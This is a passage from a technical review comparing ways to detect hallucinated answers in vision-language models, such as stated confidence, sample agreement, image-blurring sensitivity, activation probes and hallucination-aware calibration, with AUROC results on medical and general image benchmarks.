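| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Code | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Use of software tools | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
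| Multilingual questions | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Stated confidence was the weakest of the four signals in every setting except science. MIND had an advantage because the researchers trained it on labelled answers from the same dataset, while the other three used no labels.

The weak scores may be inflated. Li and colleagues published more than a thousand AUROCs for single datasets, and none is below 0.50, although an uninformative signal should fall below 0.50 about half the time. They probably reversed any signal that ranked answers the wrong way round. That would hide the kind of inversion Mason reported, and a published 0.55 for stated confidence on one dataset could have been 0.45 before the reversal.

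Asking the model whether its answer was correct and using the probability of that verdict, as Kadavath and colleagues did, worked much better than asking it to state its confidence as a number. Average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.72, depending on the model, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for stated confidence. But in measurements on the smallest model, the verdict took about 68 tokens and the number about three, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

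Stated confidence did better against methods based on repeated samples when the model was larger. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven datasets, and stated confidence beat every such method on five of them. Its average on those seven was 0.71, up from 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the agreement score in the table fell from 0.70 to 0.64. This may be because a stronger model makes fewer careless errors, and those that remain are mistakes it repeats from sample to sample.

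### When samples agree on a wrong answer

Agreement methods assume that an invented detail should change from one sample to the next, because the model has no basis for it. Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, tested this on 4,392 questions about images from inside the digestive tract. They ran nine detectors on five VLMs but did not include stated confidence as a detector. The agreement methods compared each answer with ten samples.

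Two methods need only the model's text. The better one had an average AUROC of 0.56, with 0.763 for LLaVA-Med but 0.428 for Lingshu 32B. The other, designed for medical VLMs, averaged 0.459, slightly worse than chance.

In one case, Lingshu answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples for an image of the cecum. The samples rarely contradicted one another, so the answer scored 0.105, where 0 means full consistency, and the method passed it as reliable. The cecum is the pouch where the large intestine begins, and people often count it as part of the colon. The answer is therefore imprecise rather than invented, but it shows that the method can miss an error when the model repeats it across samples.

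Errors on which at least 80% of the samples agreed made up 8.9% of all wrong answers and 20.4% of Lingshu's. These are too few to push AUROC below 0.5 on their own. Lingshu's right answers may also have varied a lot from sample to sample, and the program that looked for contradictions may have struggled with answers that averaged three words.

Agreement among repeated samples doesn't always beat stated confidence on medical images either. Byun and colleagues compared the two on radiology questions, using 20 samples per question. For InternVL3 8B, agreement did better, with an AUROC of 0.764 against 0.614 for stated confidence on open questions. For Qwen3-VL 8B, stated confidence did better, at 0.710 against 0.643. A hospital would have to test both methods on its own model before paying for 20 answers per question.

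### Changing the image

If a model invents a finding without using the image, changing the image shouldn't change the answer. Zhang's blurring test measures this directly. A program finds and blurs the region that the question asks about, and the score is the change in the model's next-token probabilities:

$$\text{VSI} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\bigr)$$

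Here $x$ is the original image, $x_\sigma$ the blurred one, $q$ the question and $f$ the model's distribution over possible next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the blur doesn't change that distribution. A low value of this measure, the visual sensitivity index (VSI), is a warning sign of fabrication.

The test worked best for Qwen2.5-VL 32B on multiple-choice questions with diagrams, where Zhang blurred the whole image. AUROC was 0.85 for mathematics and 0.87 for science, but on only 34 and 46 questions respectively. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older and weaker model, AUROC was 0.29 on mathematics, so lower sensitivity to blurring tended to go with right answers. Zhang suggests that the weaker model's errors came mostly from bad reasoning, which this test can't detect.

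On POPE's questions about objects, blurring the region gave AUROCs from 0.417 to 0.591 across the six models. Stated confidence typically reached 0.55 to 0.65 on these questions, so blurring was no improvement. One likely reason is that an absent object has no region to blur. About half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, yet the program found a region for more than 97% of all the questions, so for most absent objects it must have blurred something else. The test is therefore poorly suited to detecting invented objects, the error that matters most here.

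Low sensitivity is also common among correct answers. On POPE, 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of Qwen3-VL 8B's answers were wrong, compared with none of the most sensitive fifth. Having a person review the least sensitive answers would catch errors, but about nine in ten of those answers would be correct. The relationship reversed on MMVP, a set of questions about fine visual details, where 15% of the least sensitive answers were wrong, compared with 25% of the most sensitive.

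The test can find errors that token probability misses. Zhang shows six questions that three models all got wrong with token probabilities above 0.99 and a VSI below 0.01, meaning that blurring the relevant region barely changed the answer. A filter based on token probability would have accepted all of these answers, although token probability worked well on Ferdous's food photographs. The errors are omissions and misreadings, such as denying an object in plain view or getting a colour wrong, and Zhang doesn't describe any of them as an invented object.

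Adding the scores from the two versions of the test, one with the region blurred and one with the whole image blurred, also helped in some cases. For Qwen3-VL on POPE, the sum had an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.544 for token probability.

### Reading the model's activations

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside two open VLMs for signs that an answer ignored the image. They had each model answer questions with and without the image, then labelled the answer given with the image:

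- It was mirage-like if the model gave the same answer without the image, in similar words.
- It was not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said that it was unsure or couldn't answer.

They left out the remaining cases. They also paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings on which the model behaved differently. Both wordings in a pair share the same image and topic, so a probe trained on these pairs can't succeed just by recognising which topics lead to mirages.

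A probe given only the activations from the run with the image was right 72% of the time for Qwen3-VL 32B on radiology questions, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier using only the words of the response was right 59% of the time. On harder medical exam questions, the probe was right 57% of the time.

Accuracy on the radiology questions rose to 96% when the probe received the difference between the activations with and without the image. This result is less impressive than it looks because the label depends on whether the model refuses when the image is missing, and this probe's input includes activations from that same run. Anyone who can run the model without the image can read the reply to see whether it refused.

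The labels are also a proxy, because a model can use an X-ray properly and still give the same answer it would have guessed without one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that a mirage can't be observed directly when the image is present. Their probes therefore don't measure whether an answer is right or whether a finding is invented.

Other researchers train probes on correctness itself. In the endoscopy benchmark, Lawal and colleagues adapted a probe called ReXTrust and trained it separately for each VLM on up to 2,400 labelled answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.799 to 0.930, and it beat the next-best detector on every model by 9.5 to 33.5 points. However, each image in that benchmark comes with 12 structured questions, so a probe could score well partly by learning which kinds of question the model gets wrong, which requires no information about the particular answer.

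### Nine signals on medical images

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing nine signals on the answers of five general-purpose VLMs. SLAKE has questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, GMAI-MMBench covers many medical fields, and PATH-VQA has microscope images of tissue. The table gives AUROC over all five models together.

| Signal | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
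| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.632 | 0.557 | 0.573 |
| Probability that its answer is true | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.561 |
| Average confidence over paraphrases | 0.634 | 0.608 | 0.641 |
| Token probability | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.651 |
| Token entropy | 0.658 | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| Probe: BICR | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.589 |
| Probe: InternalInspector | 0.681 | 0.603 | 0.614 |
| Probe: SAPLMA | 0.628 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
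| Probe: CCPS | 0.543 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

Stated confidence ranked seventh, eighth and seventh, but none of the methods did well. The probes' results are the most surprising, since one of them, SAPLMA, averaged between 0.73 and 0.78 in OpenHalDet, where Li and colleagues trained it on answers from the same dataset they tested it on. In this study, the researchers trained every probe on questions about everyday photographs, and what the probes learned transferred poorly to medical images.

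Local labels can partly fix this. The team looked for thresholds with a statistical guarantee that at most 20% of accepted answers to similar new questions would be wrong. Using 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions to set the threshold for one of the probes let it accept 6.8% of answers. Using half of them to retrain the probe first raised this to 37.6%. These figures come from applying one threshold to five models of very different accuracy. When each of the three most accurate models was treated separately, the best signal could accept about half of the SLAKE answers without retraining. No signal could guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, with or without retraining.

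The concern about question types was justified. On all three datasets, a classifier trained on the same local labels but given only the question text separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probe did before retraining. But it supported much smaller guarantees than the retrained probe, so the activations did add information beyond the question text.

BICR is meant to make a probe depend on the image. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes training the probe on activations from each question, paired once with the real image and once with a blank one. Training penalizes the probe when a right answer doesn't score higher with the real image than with the blank one. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

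Even so, BICR failed a direct test of whether it detects answers given without using the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and identified the answers that did not change, a sign that the model may have ignored the image. On GMAI-MMBench, neither BICR nor any other trained probe gave these answers lower confidence, before or after retraining. Only the probability that the model assigned to its own answer being true was lower for them. The models did use the images in general, since replacing them with blank ones eliminated 61% of the correct answers. A probe can therefore predict errors fairly well and still miss answers that a model may have given without using the image.

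### Correcting stated confidence with a second signal

A hospital doesn't have to choose a single signal. Unlike rescaling, a correction with a second input can change the order of the answers. If $c$ is the confidence and $h$ is a score from a hallucination detector, a formula such as

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a c - b h + d)}}$$

with $a$, $b$ and $d$ fitted on answers of known correctness, can put an answer stated at 80% above one stated at 90% if the second has a much worse hallucination score.

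Byun and colleagues call this approach hallucination-aware calibration. Their second input comes from detectors that check whether an answer is grounded in the image, for example by comparing the model's outputs for the original image and an altered version. Across eight VLMs, the correction raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points. The gain was largest for stated confidence on open questions, at 10.1 points. On those questions, the AUROC of InternVL3 8B's stated confidence rose from 0.614 to 0.742, but measuring confidence by agreement among 20 sampled answers scored 0.764 without the correction.

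The correction hardly worked on yes/no and similar closed questions. AUROC for stated confidence rose from 0.600 to 0.608 for Qwen3-VL 8B and fell from 0.558 to 0.547 for LLaVA-NeXT 7B. A model with two options can easily give the same answer to the original and the altered image for different reasons, so comparing the two answers is less informative. Byun and colleagues got better results on these questions by using the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

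### What each signal requires

Access decides which of these signals a hospital can use at all.

| Signal | What it requires | Available in a chat interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One short reply | Yes |
| Agreement | 5 to 20 further answers | Yes, but slowly |
| Comparing answers with and without the image | One further answer | Yes |
| Token probability or entropy | The model's output probabilities | Usually not |
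| Visual sensitivity index | Output probabilities and an altered image | Usually not |
| Activation probes | The model's weights and, usually, labelled answers | No |
| Hallucination-aware calibration | Labelled answers and a hallucination score | Only with extra software |

Response length also requires no extra computation, but on chest X-rays it mostly reflected the type of question. Agreement is by far the slowest signal a chat user can obtain. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B, 100 examples took about 11 seconds for stated confidence and about 440 for agreement. Perplexity took under five seconds because it reuses probabilities the model has already computed.

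A chat user who suspects an invented finding can try a crude version of the image test by asking the same question in a new chat without the picture. For example, if the model again reports a fracture of the same rib without the X-ray, its first report is weak evidence that the X-ray shows one. A matching "yes" to a yes/no question tells the user much less, because two unrelated guesses will often agree.
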